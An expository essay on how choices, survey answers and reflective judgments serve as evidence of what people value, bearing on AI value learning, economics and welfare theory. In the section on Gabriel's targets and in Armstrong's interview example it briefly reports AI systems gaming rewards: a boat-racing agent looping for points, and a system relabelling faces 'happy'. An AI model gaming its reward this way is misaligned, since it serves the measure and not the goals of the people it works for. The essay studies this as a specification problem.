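# Revealed, stated and reflective preferences as evidence for value learning

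## What counts as evidence of what a person values?

Economists, psychologists and philosophers use people's choices, answers to questions, considered judgments and reports of how they feel as evidence of what they value. An observer infers a person's revealed preferences from what they choose among the available options, and their stated preferences from what they say. Reflective preferences are those a person holds, or would hold, with adequate information and thought. Welfare economists have argued for decades about which deserves the most weight. Developers of AI systems now face the same question, because they train their systems on clicks, ratings and written feedback.

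Suppose a woman scrolls through a social media feed from 10 p.m. to 1 a.m. The week before, she said in a survey that the feed is a waste of her time. She has set a 30-minute daily limit on the app, but she dismisses the warning when it appears. Still, a few of the videos make her laugh, and she enjoys a friend's photographs from a trip.

Somebody who had only the app's usage log would conclude that she wanted to keep scrolling, since she could have stopped at any moment. Her survey answer suggests that she wants less of the feed, or none. The limit she set suggests that she wants thirty minutes of it, rather than zero or three hours. Setting the limit was also a choice, so her actions conflict with each other as well as with her words. Her enjoyment is a reason to doubt the survey answer, at least for the first part of the evening.

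The woman is invented but her situation is common. In a Pew Research Center survey of 9,750 US adults, 53% said they spend too much time on their smartphone, as Bishop, Sidoti and Anderson reported in *About half of Americans say they spend too much time* (2026). Some 45% had tried to cut back in the past year, and only a quarter of those called themselves very or extremely successful. On social media in particular, 47% of Americans worry that they spend too much time, according to YouGov's *Are Americans spending too much time on social media?*

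### Preference, utility, welfare and value

A preference is a person's ranking of one option over another. "At midnight she ranks the feed above sleep" states a preference, but "she likes the feed" does not, because it compares the feed with nothing. Philosophers and economists disagree about what such a ranking is, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) sets out the main positions. Behaviourists hold that preferences are only patterns in choice. Mentalists hold that they are states of mind that lead to choices in combination with beliefs, and they point out that people have preferences about things they can never choose, such as which lottery prize they win. If the woman answers a survey about her preferences, a behaviourist treats her answer as one more piece of behaviour, while a mentalist can treat it as a report from someone with privileged access to her own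 mind.

A utility function u assigns numbers to options so that u(A) > u(B) exactly when the person prefers A to B. In the simplest version, only the order of the numbers matters. If she prefers sleep to the feed, 2 and 1 represent that as well as 200 and 1. Such a function exists only if her preferences are complete (she can rank any two options) and transitive (if she ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, she ranks A at least as high as C). Afriat's theorem gives the condition under which a finite record of purchases fits a utility function. The numbers do not measure pleasure. Economists once used "utility" to mean pleasure, but dropped that sense in the early twentieth century after Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody could measure pleasure accurately.

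Welfare is how well a person's life goes for that person. Different theories identify it with material conditions, satisfied wishes or states of mind. Under any of these theories, what a person prefers can differ from what is good for them, because people also care about things other than themselves. If the woman had stayed up to comfort a friend, she would have got what she wanted and been no better off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes from cases like this that it does not seem possible to tie preferences closely to both choice and welfare.

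A person's values are what she takes to be good or worth promoting, such as friendship, health or fairness, and they bear on many choices at once. They are broader than her judgments between particular options, which are evidence about her values but do not fully capture them. *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (2026) makes this point about tests of AI systems.

Reflective preferences are the hardest of the three kinds to observe. The philosopher Richard Arneson described a person's "ideally considered" preferences as those she would have after thorough deliberation, with all the relevant information, in a calm mood and without mistakes in reasoning. Reflective preferences may not exist until the person reflects. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) treats preferences in new situations as formed through reflection. If so, the questions that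 prompt the reflection may partly shape the answer. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) defines reflective endorsement as a person's support for a course of events, judged in hindsight by her later preferences, so her view of an evening could differ between the next morning and the next year.

### Prediction and justification

We can judge any source by how well it predicts what a person will do later and by how far it justifies acting on her behalf. The woman's usage log is probably the best available guide to what she will do tomorrow night, but that doesn't settle whether it entitles a company to keep serving her videos at half past twelve.

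Economists have a version of this distinction. *How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) separates revealed preferences, the tastes that would explain someone's observed actions, from normative preferences, the person's actual interests. Economic policy analysis almost always assumes that the two are identical. Retirement saving shows why that is a strong assumption. David Laibson, a co-author of the paper, gave figures for a typical American firm in lecture slides. After a year on the job, 40% of employees have joined the pension plan if they must sign up for it, 50% if they only have to tick one box, 70% if the firm requires everyone to choose, and 90% if it enrols everyone and lets them leave. Each figure is a sound prediction for its own arrangement. Laibson (2010) asked which of them is the normative preference, and called equating what people do with what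 they should do a philosophical position.

A person's stated preferences can predict her behaviour poorly and still help justify a claim about what she values. Beshears and colleagues described a company where two-thirds of survey respondents said they were saving too little. A third of these planned to raise their contributions within two months, but almost none did. Economists traditionally respond that behaviour has consequences for the person and talk has few. Beshears and colleagues replied that behaviour, like talk, is sometimes meant to impress other people, and that it would be strange to work out someone's interests without considering her own opinion of them.

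They also listed five circumstances in which choices are poor evidence of interests: passively accepting a default, facing a complex decision, having little experience of it, being the target of marketing, and facing costs and benefits that fall at different times. A feed that plays the next video automatically, sells advertising and leaves its user tired the next day involves at least three of these. However, the woman has presumably had years of practice with her phone, which makes her choices better evidence. New credit card holders pay four times as much in fees as experienced ones, which suggests that people learn to avoid some mistakes. The paper recommends that governments advise people, without compelling them, where the different measures of their interests agree, and withdraw where the measures conflict. By that standard, her mixed record would justify very little interference.

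The essay *Conditional revealed preference* would narrow the gap between the two questions by proposing that a claim about someone's actual values should predict what she would do in substantially different situations, for instance with other information or other expectations about how people around her will behave. "She really wants to sleep" would then mean, roughly, that she would stop watching videos if they did not start automatically, or if her friends had logged off. This usefully makes the claim testable, but it does not settle which of the possible situations should count, and the four pension arrangements differ on that point.

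### Value learning and reward models

Value learning means building a system that infers from data what people value and acts on the result. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, contrasted it with writing values directly into a machine, which is very difficult. One technique, inverse reinforcement learning, works backwards from behaviour to the goals that would make it sensible, but many different goals fit the same behaviour. Three hours of scrolling could be explained equally well by a love of the videos or a wish to put off thinking about tomorrow. People also care about outcomes they never get a chance to act on, so a system has to extrapolate from the few it has seen. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) calls this the value generalization problem.

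A reward model predicts which outputs people approve of, and developers use its predictions to train another model. Typically, people compare two answers from a chatbot, the reward model learns to give higher scores to the kind they pick, and the chatbot learns to produce answers that score well. The reward model therefore learns to predict approval, and people approve of answers for many reasons. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) examined conversations in which users set out to discuss values or controversial subjects, and sorted the reasons they gave for preferring one answer to another. Only 11.4% of the feedback mentioned agreement with the user's values; general quality mattered far more. That figure would be too low if some users were influenced by their values without saying so, as they may have been. Even so, IEAI (2026), a research institute in Munich, observed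 that most widely used AI systems rest on the assumption, sometimes unspoken, that a system that matches people's preferences will also match their values.

### Gabriel's list of targets

If a system is to serve people, somebody has to decide what it should track. The philosopher Iason Gabriel, of the AI company DeepMind, distinguished six candidates, and most later positions fall somewhere among them. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, defined them for one person with one AI system. Applied to the woman with the feed, they come out roughly like this:

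| Target | The system does | In her case |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | what she tells it, taken literally | It shuts the app after 30 minutes, even in the middle of a message to a friend |
| Expressed intentions | what she means by what she tells it | It stops the videos and lets her finish the message |
| Revealed preferences | what her behaviour indicates she prefers | It keeps the feed going until she puts the phone down |
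| Ideal preferences | what she would want if she were rational and informed | It stops where she would stop if she knew how the next day would feel |
| Interests | what is objectively best for her | It protects her sleep, and perhaps her contact with friends |
| Values | what it morally ought to do, as she or her society defines that | It also considers other people, such as colleagues who need her awake |

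Gabriel reached each target by finding faults in the one before. A system that obeys instructions literally can produce results the person did not want, as when King Midas's food turned to gold. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an AI system trained to maximise its score circled endlessly, collecting points without finishing the race. A system that understands intentions avoids these failures, but people can intend foolish or harmful things. Revealed preferences have the advantage of coming from data that a system can observe. However, they are uninformative about situations people rarely meet, such as emergencies, and they include preferences for things that harm the chooser, preferences about how other people should live, and preferences that people have lowered to fit a life of deprivation.

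Ideal preferences, which Gabriel also calls informed preferences, are what a person would prefer on reflection, without errors of fact or reasoning. However, somebody has to correct the observed preferences, and a well-informed person who reasons well can still have cruel or self-destructive aims. A stricter definition of "rational" could exclude a person who devotes her life to counting blades of grass, but philosophers disagree about what the definition should include. Gabriel found more agreement on the basic elements of well-being, such as health, security and social relationships, which is a reason to target interests instead of preferences. But stealing may be in someone's interest, and that does not entitle her to steal. The remaining option is to target values, which leaves open which values to use and who chooses them.

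He proposed that AI should follow principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse as fair, and that such principles can combine several of the targets. He also argued that data cannot settle the choice among the targets, because people may be mistaken in what they do and believe, so no number of observed choices can establish what a system ought to do. Four years later, *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) described an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough, but noted that developers still relied heavily on preferences and clicks.

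The table has no separate row for stated preferences. Instructions and expressed intentions come closest, but a survey answer is neither. For example, the woman who called the feed a waste of time was not asking anyone to do anything about it.

### Why the sources agree, and when they separate

People often treat choices, statements and feelings as interchangeable, even though they are very different things. Armstrong's explanation is that they go together in everyday life. Someone who regrets a thing usually avoids it afterwards and complains about it, so her behaviour, words and emotions are all evidence of the same preference. He compared this to a town with only two kinds of weather, bright sun and snowstorms. Air pressure, wind, cloud and temperature all change together there, so any one of them works as a measure of the weather. Once the town also gets rain or still, grey days, they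 no longer change together, and one measure is not enough.

Armstrong argued that powerful AI would take people out of familiar conditions, and that people would want it to, since a world without absolute poverty would itself be unfamiliar. People's choices might then point to one outcome, their statements to a second, and their regrets to a third. The reason for trusting any of these sources was that they had agreed, so deciding between them once they disagreed would take a theory of what human values are. Armstrong accepts that several measures with different weaknesses make a better guide than any single one, even without a theory, but points out that one still has to say what counts as a measure failing.

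He later gave an example in a 2022 interview, AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*. An AI system earns reward for images labelled "happy", and at first every such image shows a smiling face with the word "happy" written across it. Once the system can change the writing, it can put "happy" on faces that are not smiling. Nothing in its original data required it to distinguish the face from the word.

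Armstrong noted that such evidence can fail even in quite ordinary conditions, as when witnesses lie in court or people pay to be frightened at the cinema. Social media feeds may be another case. *Before You Scroll Again* (Ahmed, Enkmann and colleagues, 2026) followed 21 people, mostly undergraduates, for a week and asked them to rate their regret after 1,445 social media sessions. They regretted longer sessions slightly more (a correlation of 0.20). They should have regretted them less if time spent were a good measure of how much they valued a session. They regretted sessions they rated as meaningful only a little less (−0.18). Regret correlated most strongly with having stayed longer than intended (0.48), though people reported both on the same short questionnaire, which may have inflated the figure. *Social media, wasting time, and product traps* (Sunstein, 2026) similarly reported that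 people who had been happier during a month without Facebook still demanded a significant sum to stay off it for another.

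## What can a person's choices reveal?

Economists have spent almost ninety years studying what can be inferred from a list of a shopper's purchases and the prices at the time. Such a list can show that her choices were inconsistent, and it lets an observer rank some of the things she could have bought. It doesn't record what she believed, which options she noticed or which purchases she would call mistakes, so inferring her interests from it requires assumptions about these.

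### Consistent and inconsistent shoppers

Economists were explaining demand with utility functions that nobody could measure when Paul Samuelson proposed, in 1938, to start from purchases instead. If a shopper buys one bundle of goods when she could have afforded another, she reveals a preference for the one she bought. Under Samuelson's weak axiom, she cannot reveal the opposite preference on another occasion. This rules out direct contradictions between two bundles but can miss a longer cycle, in which she chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A. Hendrik Houthakker's strong axiom (1950) rules out cycles of any length, and he showed that utility maximisation implies no further restriction on her choices.

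Both men assumed that the observer knows what the shopper would buy at all possible prices. *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory* (Demuynck and Hjertstrand, 2019) recounts how Sydney Afriat turned in 1967 to the more realistic case of a finite list of purchases, which needed a slightly weaker condition than Houthakker's. In 1982 Hal Varian gave this condition its present name, the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP), and provided a fast algorithm for checking it.

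Let xₜ be the bundle a person buys on occasion t and pₜ the prices that day, so any other bundle x would have cost pₜ·x. Then xₜ is revealed preferred to x if x would have cost no more than xₜ, and strictly revealed preferred if x would have cost less. A list of purchases satisfies GARP if it contains no chain in which each bundle is revealed preferred to the next and the last is strictly revealed preferred to the first. The last preference must be strict for a chain to violate GARP, because someone who is indifferent between two bundles at the same price may buy one this week and the other next week.

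For example, suppose a shopper has 10 to spend on apples and bread. In the first week an apple costs 1 and a loaf costs 2, and she buys 2 apples and 4 loaves, written (2, 4). In the second week the prices swap, and she buys (4, 2). Each purchase uses up her 10. But in the first week (4, 2) would have cost only 8, so she strictly revealed a preference for (2, 4). In the second week (2, 4) would have cost only 8, so she strictly revealed the reverse. No utility function on which more is better can explain both purchases.

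Now suppose she had bought (4, 3) in the first week and (3, 4) in the second. Each again costs 10, but the other bundle would have cost 11, which she could not afford. Her choices are consistent, but she never had to choose between the two bundles, so the observer cannot tell which she prefers.

### Afriat's theorem

It is easy to see that anyone who maximises a utility function satisfies GARP, because going round a forbidden chain would make the utility of the first bundle greater than itself. Afriat proved the converse. In the version given by Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, these statements about a finite list of purchases are equivalent:

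- The list satisfies GARP.
- For every purchase t there are a number uₜ and a positive number λₜ such that, for every pair s and t, uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ).
- Some continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function has each purchase as its best affordable bundle.

The middle formula states the Afriat inequalities. Demuynck and Hjertstrand read uₜ as the utility of bundle xₜ and λₜ as the extra utility one more unit of money would have given the shopper. A concave utility function never rises above its tangents, so the utility of xₛ is at most uₜ plus the slope at xₜ times the change from xₜ to xₛ. If she spends her money as well as she can, the slope for each good is its price times λₜ, and substituting that gives the inequality.

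In the contradictory example, pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ) is 8 − 10 = −2 in both directions, so the inequalities become u₂ ≤ u₁ − 2λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ − 2λ₂. Each bundle would need a lower utility than the other, which is impossible when both λs are positive. In the consistent example the difference is +1, so the inequalities become u₂ ≤ u₁ + λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ + λ₂. With both λs equal to 1, the utilities (u₁, u₂) can be (10, 10), (10, 11) or (11, 10).

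Afriat's method turns any such solution into a utility function: the utility of x is the smallest value of uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(x − xₜ) over all the purchases. For a apples and b loaves, the solution (10, 10) gives the smaller of a + 2b and 2a + b, and the solution (10, 11) gives the smaller of a + 2b and 2a + b + 1. Both functions explain the shopper's two purchases, but under the first she is indifferent between them, and under the other she prefers the second purchase.

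Because of the theorem, economists can use GARP to test for utility maximisation without assuming a particular formula for utility. If they assumed one and the data did not fit, the formula might be wrong even if the shopper did maximise utility. The inequalities are also linear in the unknown numbers, so a computer can quickly find out whether they have a solution. The theorem also shows that nobody can use a consistent list to test whether utility is continuous or concave, because if any reasonable preference fits the list, a continuous and concave one fits too. A preference is "reasonable" here if some small change to a bundle would always be an improvement. Without an assumption of that kind, every list would fit, since the shopper could be indifferent between everything.

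### How close is close enough?

Most real shoppers violate GARP somewhere, so economists measure by how much. The most common measure is Afriat's critical cost efficiency index. It counts a purchase as preferred to another bundle only if that bundle would have cost at most a fraction e of what the shopper spent. The index is the highest e at which the contradictions disappear. In the example, when e is 0.9, the limit is 9 and the rejected bundles cost 8, so the contradiction remains. When e is 0.8, the limit is 8 and neither bundle costs less than that, so the shopper could be indifferent between them and her index is 0.8.

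That figure could mean that she wasted up to a fifth of her money. It could also mean, as Dziewulski and colleagues describe, that she cannot tell similar bundles apart. These are quite different facts about a person, but the index does not distinguish between them.

Varian (1990), in *Goodness-of-Fit for Revealed Preference Tests*, calculated violation indices for 38 consumers and found their choices very close to optimal. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, studied 1,055 regular customers of a supermarket chain in southern China. Over 24 months of buying meat and vegetables, the customers averaged 0.946 on the efficiency index, though only 15.5% had no violations. The same people then averaged 0.941 in an experiment. In each of 22 rounds, they divided 100 tokens between two accounts with different exchange rates, knowing that only one account,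 picked at random, would pay out.

The average scores in the supermarket and the token experiment were nearly the same, but individual people's scores in the two settings were uncorrelated. This casts doubt on the view that the index measures a general ability to choose in line with one's preferences. Chen and colleagues also shuffled each person's spending shares between rounds of the experiment or months of supermarket purchases. Fewer than 5% of the shuffled records scored higher than the real one for 77% of people in the experiment, but for only 23% in the supermarket. Most customers' month-to-month changes were therefore hard to distinguish from noise, despite the high average score.

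### Rich data and weak tests

A good score means little if a bad one was unlikely. In the apples and bread example, someone who picked a random point on each week's budget line would satisfy GARP eight times out of nine. In *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*, Crawford and Tian (2026) studied how this share changes as the number of goods grows. In the paper's opening illustration, it rises from 82% of possible behaviour with two goods to 95% with three, though one might expect shoppers to contradict themselves more often when they have more to keep track of.

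Their main result is that, for a fixed number of purchases, the share that passes approaches one exponentially fast as the number of goods grows. With K goods, the share is at least 1 − Ce^(−cK), where C is the number of cycles the purchases could form and c is a positive constant that depends on how prices vary. The proof assumes that relative prices stay within fixed bounds and keep differing from good to good as more goods are added.

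This is because a contradiction requires a cycle of preferences. In every cycle, the shopper could have afforded at least one bundle on another occasion when average prices across all goods, relative to the budget, were higher than on the day they bought it. This is possible only if the bundle is weighted heavily towards goods that were unusually cheap on that other occasion. Many bundles are when there are only two goods, but with hundreds of goods, almost every way of dividing a budget spreads it too evenly, just as almost every long series of coin flips comes out close to half heads.

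The effect is large for realistic numbers of goods and purchases. Crawford and Tian ran simulations with price variation taken from the grocery purchases of 2,100 households in Denver. With ten purchases and nine goods, over 90% of possible behaviour passed the test. With fifty purchases, the pass rate rose more slowly as goods were added, but it still reached 95% at twenty goods.

A supermarket stocks thousands of products, and each customer makes a limited number of trips. An analyst looking for a utility function that fits all of a customer's purchases will almost certainly find one, even if the customer chose by rolling dice. The fit is therefore no evidence that the customer was pursuing anything, and other functions will fit equally well but disagree about products the customer has never bought. The theorem behind this result covers only purchases from a budget, so it doesn't apply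 to clicks, which have no prices. But clicks have a simpler version of the problem. If a video service never offers the same clip twice, no two of a viewer's choices can contradict each other.

Analysts can make the test stricter by assuming more about preferences. For 24 goods and ten purchases, Crawford and Tian put the share that passes at 0.9996. The share falls to at most 0.07 if the analyst assumes that the goods fall into six groups of four and that a shopper's preferences within a group do not depend on what she buys from the other groups. Chen and colleagues relied on such an assumption when they studied meat and vegetables apart from everything else. The assumption is often sensible, but it is a claim about what people want that the analyst makes before looking at their choices.

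Collecting more choices does not remove the need for such assumptions. *Preference Identification* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2017) describes an experimenter who offers a subject one pair of fractions between 0 and 1 after another. The subject always prefers the larger number, but however many answers she collects, some preference agrees with all of them and still ranks 0 above 1. Her estimates are sure to approach the truth only if she assumes that his preferences follow some objective order, such as more of a good being better than less. Chambers and colleagues consider this assumption natural for bundles of goods or lotteries over money, but unreasonable for things like school places, which people rank in different ways. Films and news articles look more like school places.

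### Choices that vary from day to day

People often choose differently from the same options on different days. Random utility models treat this as normal. On each occasion, option i has a utility of vᵢ + εᵢ, where vᵢ is fixed and εᵢ varies randomly, and the person picks whichever option comes out highest. If the random parts are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer right tail) with scale σ, the probability of choosing i is given by the logit formula:

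P(i) = exp(vᵢ/σ) / Σⱼ exp(vⱼ/σ)

The sum runs over all the options on offer. With two options, the formula simplifies to ln(P(A)/P(B)) = (v_A − v_B)/σ.

If a man picks coffee over tea on 73 mornings out of 100, then ln(0.73/0.27) is about 1, so the utility of coffee exceeds that of tea by about one σ, the scale of the noise in his choices. His choices identify only this ratio of the utility difference to the noise. Adding 10 to both utilities, or doubling both along with σ, wouldn't change how often he picks coffee. He may have a strong preference and variable moods, or a mild preference and steady moods. If his sister picks coffee 95% of the time, her ratio is about 3, but we can't conclude that she cares more about coffee than he does, because she may just be more regular in her habits.

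The noise term also combines mistakes with changes in what is better for him. On some of the 27 mornings when he drank tea, he may have had a sore throat, which made tea the better choice. On others he may have reached for the wrong tin. The formula is also restrictive because it implies that adding a third drink would leave the ratio of coffee to tea unchanged, which is implausible if the third drink is another brand of tea.

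Choice frequencies can also fail to show which tastes belong together. Suppose half of a streaming service's viewers rank comedies first, then thrillers, documentaries and westerns, and the other half rank thrillers first, then comedies, westerns and documentaries. If both halves swapped their last two places, each genre would still be chosen as often as before from any selection of genres. Comedy fans would now prefer westerns to documentaries, but this change could not be detected from the overall frequencies alone.

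All these models have to assume how people make errors, because we cannot infer from behaviour alone both what a person values and how rationally she pursues it.

### Beliefs, menus and other people

The philosopher Daniel Hausman objects that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. Romeo drinks poison because he believes that Juliet is dead. A life with her was available, but he does not prefer death to that life. Economists can reply that we should describe the options as the chooser sees them, so that Romeo chose death over life without Juliet. That is surely right, but the observer then has to know what Romeo believed, which his choice does not show.

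A person's choices can sometimes reveal what she believes. If she would rather win £10 if it rains than if it is sunny, she presumably thinks rain is more likely. This inference assumes that £10 is worth as much to her on a wet day as on a dry one. In practice, the easiest way to find out what people believe is usually to ask them, which revealed preference theory was supposed to make unnecessary.

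Amartya Sen objected that a person's choice between two options can depend on the menu, meaning the full set of options available. A guest at a dinner party sees one apple left in the fruit basket and politely takes nothing. If there had been two apples, she would have taken one. No fixed ranking of "apple" and "nothing" produces both choices, yet her behaviour is not irrational. A menu can also tell a person something about whoever is offering it. In another of Sen's examples, a man would accept an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but goes home when the acquaintance offers him a choice of tea or cocaine.

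An observer can save the theory by describing the options more finely, since taking the last apple is a different act from taking one of two. But with no limit on redescription, the observer can explain away any contradiction. The shopper who bought (2, 4) and then (4, 2) might have preferred bread in the first week and apples in the second. To reject that explanation but accept that the guest was being polite, the observer needs a view about which differences could matter to a sensible person. Sen took this to show that nobody can judge whether choices are consistent without looking beyond the choices to what the person was trying to do.

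Choices also depend on what other people choose. Economists normally take everyone else's use of a product as given when they measure what it is worth to its users. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, argue that this method goes wrong when a popular product makes life worse for people without it. Their 2023 draft gives the examples of people who feel left out because they do not use social media and people who have low status because they do not own luxury brands.

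In a working paper, Bursztyn and colleagues estimated the welfare that TikTok and Instagram produce, using experiments that gave college students real incentives. The standard measure was positive, but it became negative when they counted the costs to non-users, and large shares of active users preferred each platform not to exist. A student can consistently want to be on TikTok as long as her friends are and wish that none of them were. Her daily use is good evidence of the first preference but no evidence about the second, because she never gets to choose whether the platform exists. This may partly explain why people who were happier during a month without Facebook still demanded money to stay off it for another month.

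Defenders of revealed preference can fairly point out that the experiments still used choices as evidence and just offered more options. But someone had to suspect that an option was missing, and the students' ordinary behaviour gave no hint of it. The estimates come from college students and two platforms, so they do not show how common such traps are.

### Repairing the link between choice and welfare

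Beshears and colleagues identified five warning signs that choices may be unreliable, including defaults and complexity. They also proposed six methods for inferring what is in people's interests, which they meant to be used together. Each method needs an assumption that cannot be inferred from choices.

| Approach | Evidence | What an analyst has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Structural estimation | Behaviour, fitted to a model with both interests and errors, such as present bias | The model draws the line between the two in the right place |
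| Active decisions | Choices people make when there is no default | Having to decide does not distort the decision |
| Asymptotic choice | Choices after long experience | People have learned what suits them and have not just formed a habit |
| Aggregated revealed preferences | The average choice of many people | They have similar interests, and their errors cancel out |
| Reported preferences | What people say about their goals | They know their goals and report them honestly |
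| Informed preferences | Choices after people receive relevant information | Somebody can pick the information without steering the result |

The blog post *Revealed preferences* (Healthcare Economist, 2008) quotes an argument that, in a stable environment, people's first choices are likely to be further from their interests than the choices they make after many rounds of experience, so the later choices deserve more weight. If similar people make noisy errors, their combined behaviour can reflect their interests even though no single decision does.

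The pension plans from the previous section show the limits of averaging. At a firm with a default, inertia pushed everyone towards it, so averaging their choices doesn't remove the error. The enrolment rate under forced choice is more trustworthy only if we already believe that defaults mislead people and deadlines do not. Experience doesn't reliably remove error either. After years of scrolling, the woman with the social media feed may have learned exactly how much of it she likes, or she may have acquired a habit she would be glad to lose, and her usage log would look the same either way.

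*Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008; final version 2009) takes a more cautious approach. It keeps choice as the standard but uses only choices that stay consistent across circumstances. An option x is unambiguously chosen over y if the person never chooses y when x is available, whatever the default, the time of day or the wording. Under weak assumptions this relation contains no cycles, so it can serve as a guide to welfare. Bernheim and Rangel showed that any criterion that ranks more options must sometimes overrule a choice. When people satisfy the usual axioms, the relation gives the same answers as standard welfare economics.

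Defining welfare directly in terms of choice is appealing partly because the analyst does not have to guess what lies behind the choices. In *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, Bernheim argued that attempts to infer a person's well-being from her behaviour run into serious conceptual difficulties, and that a choice-based definition avoids assumptions about underlying objectives that may be impossible to verify.

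The drawback is that the method often gives no answer in the cases where people most want guidance. An employee who would join the pension plan under automatic enrolment but stay out if she had to sign up has not unambiguously chosen either option. The woman with the feed chose thirty minutes when she set her limit and three hours when she dismissed the warning, so the method cannot rank those two either.

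The method also requires assumptions, although Bernheim and Rangel say that in principle it needs only data on choices. The analyst has to decide when two situations offer the same options, and Sen's apple shows that this takes judgment. The word "never" also covers situations that nobody has observed. To rank more options, the analyst can set aside some choices as mistakes, such as those the woman made at midnight when she was tired. That requires a reason to trust her evening decision to set a limit over her midnight decision to ignore it. Her choices don't provide that reason, since she made both, so the obvious next step is to ask her.

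## When can survey answers about value be trusted?

Researchers can ask people about things they never get to choose, such as whether TikTok exists or whether a wilderness they will never visit survives. The evidence suggests that people's answers show fairly reliably which of two things they value more, but less reliably how many dollars either is worth to them. Answers also seem to improve when people believe a decision depends on what they say. Most of this evidence comes from economists who wanted to put a price on damage to nature.

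### Values that leave no trace in markets

When an oil spill kills fish, fishermen lose roughly the market value of the fish they would have caught. But a woman in Ohio may care about the coast of Alaska without ever planning to see it. She buys nothing because of it, so her purchases cannot show how much she cares. Economists call the value she places on the coast passive use value. A panel of experts looked for behaviour that could be used to estimate it, even indirectly, and found none (Arrow, Solow and colleagues, *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation*, 1993).

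In 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez hit a reef in Prince William Sound, Alaska, and spilled 11 million gallons of crude oil. One estimate put the value of the lost recreation at $4 million. A survey of the American public put the passive use value at about $3 billion (Carson, *Contingent Valuation*, 2012).

### The Exxon Valdez survey

That survey used contingent valuation, a method in which interviewers describe a specific change and ask what people would pay for it. The answers are contingent on the scenario, so researchers put most of their effort into describing it. Carson, Mitchell and colleagues (2003) report spending 18 months on focus groups, trial interviews and four pilot surveys in *Contingent Valuation and Lost Passive Use*. The state of Alaska paid for the work because it planned to sue Exxon. Interviewers then visited a random sample of American homes and questioned 1,043 people.

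Each interview took about 40 minutes, and nearly half of that time was spent on explanation. The interviewer used maps and photographs to describe the sound and the spill. Respondents learned that the oil had killed between 75,000 and 150,000 birds but threatened no species with extinction, and that natural processes would clear almost all the remaining oil from the beaches within a few years. The interviewer then described a plan to prevent a second such spill. Two Coast Guard ships would escort every tanker through the sound. Oil companies would pay a special tax, and every household would also pay a one-time tax.

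Before asking for a vote, the interviewer listed respectable reasons for voting no, such as having better uses for the money. The respondent then said whether she would vote for the plan if it cost her household a particular amount, which the researchers had picked at random from four. Support fell as the cost rose:

| Cost to the household | Would vote for the plan |
|---|---|
| $10 | 67% |
| $30 | 52% |
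| $60 | 51% |
| $120 | 34% |

A second question raised the price to $60 for people who had voted yes at $30 and lowered it to $10 for those who had voted no. If someone accepted $30 but refused $60, the most they would pay was between the two. From these intervals, Carson and colleagues estimated that 54% of people would pay more than $30 and 38% more than $60, so the median was between those prices. A smooth curve fitted to the same answers put the median at $30 and the mean at $97. The mean was higher because a minority would pay far more than everyone else.

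The researchers originally reported $2.8 billion, which is the median multiplied by the number of English-speaking households. Using the mean instead gives a higher total from the same answers. If each person would pay only the lowest amount in her interval, the mean is $53.60 and the total is $4.87 billion. A curve fitted later gives a total of $7.19 billion. The median shows what a majority would vote for, but economists need the mean to add up everybody's benefits.

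Some people who voted no did value the coast. About 18% volunteered that Exxon or the oil industry should pay for the ships, and they were much less willing to pay than otherwise similar people. When Carson and colleagues adjusted for this objection, median willingness to pay rose to $37. The researchers generally chose options that would lower the estimate, such as counting "don't know" as a no and leaving out photographs of oiled birds. Another organisation repeated the survey nationally two years later and got almost identical results, so the answers were stable, though they could still have been too high.

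Exxon settled for $1 billion in damages and restitution, on top of more than $2 billion it had spent responding to the spill and restoring the area.

### What the NOAA panel recommended

Exxon sponsored research criticizing the method. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which had to write rules for future spills, asked a panel led by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow to judge the method. The panel found several of the criticisms compelling. For example, a household that would pay $50 to prevent one spill would hardly pay $50 to prevent each of many other kinds of environmental damage, since the total could exceed its income.

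Arrow and colleagues recommended that interviewers question a random sample, preferably face to face, and that just before the main question they remind people of similar places that remain undamaged. They wanted respondents to keep in mind what else they could spend the money on. They also recommended asking people to vote on a tax at a stated price and explain their votes, rather than asking for the most they would pay. People rarely have to put a price on a public good, and they can name a huge sum to make a point without having to pay it, but voters do sometimes decide whether to tax themselves for a park or a school.

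The panel concluded that surveys of this quality could be "the starting point of a judicial process", in which each side would argue about the figure. It expected people to overstate what they would pay and saw no mechanical way to correct for that. It also placed the burden of proof on the people running a survey and listed failures that would make the results unreliable, such as answers that did not respond to the size of the damage.

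### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

William Desvousges and colleagues asked visitors to a shopping mall what they would pay to stop migratory birds from dying in oil-filled ponds. One group read that the money would save 2,000 birds, another 20,000 and a third 200,000. On average, the three groups offered about the same amount.

Economists call this insensitivity to scope. It is reasonable to care less about each additional bird, but odd to pay a substantial amount for the first 2,000 and nothing for the next 198,000. Critics concluded that people were paying for the "warm glow" of supporting a good cause, which depends little on how much good the money does. If so, the answers show approval of saving birds but do not measure its value.

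The survey's wording may also explain the result. Respondents also read that the birds at risk made up "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" or "about 2%" of the population. Carson argues that many professional ecologists would have treated these as much the same. Michael Hanemann later repeated the study in a shopping mall with 1% and 10% of the population at risk, and people offered significantly more when 10% was at risk. Carson also counted 30 comparisons in which one group valued a larger version of something, a separate group valued a smaller version, and the difference in scale affected their answers. In two large in-person surveys, people said they would pay almost twice as much for the larger version.

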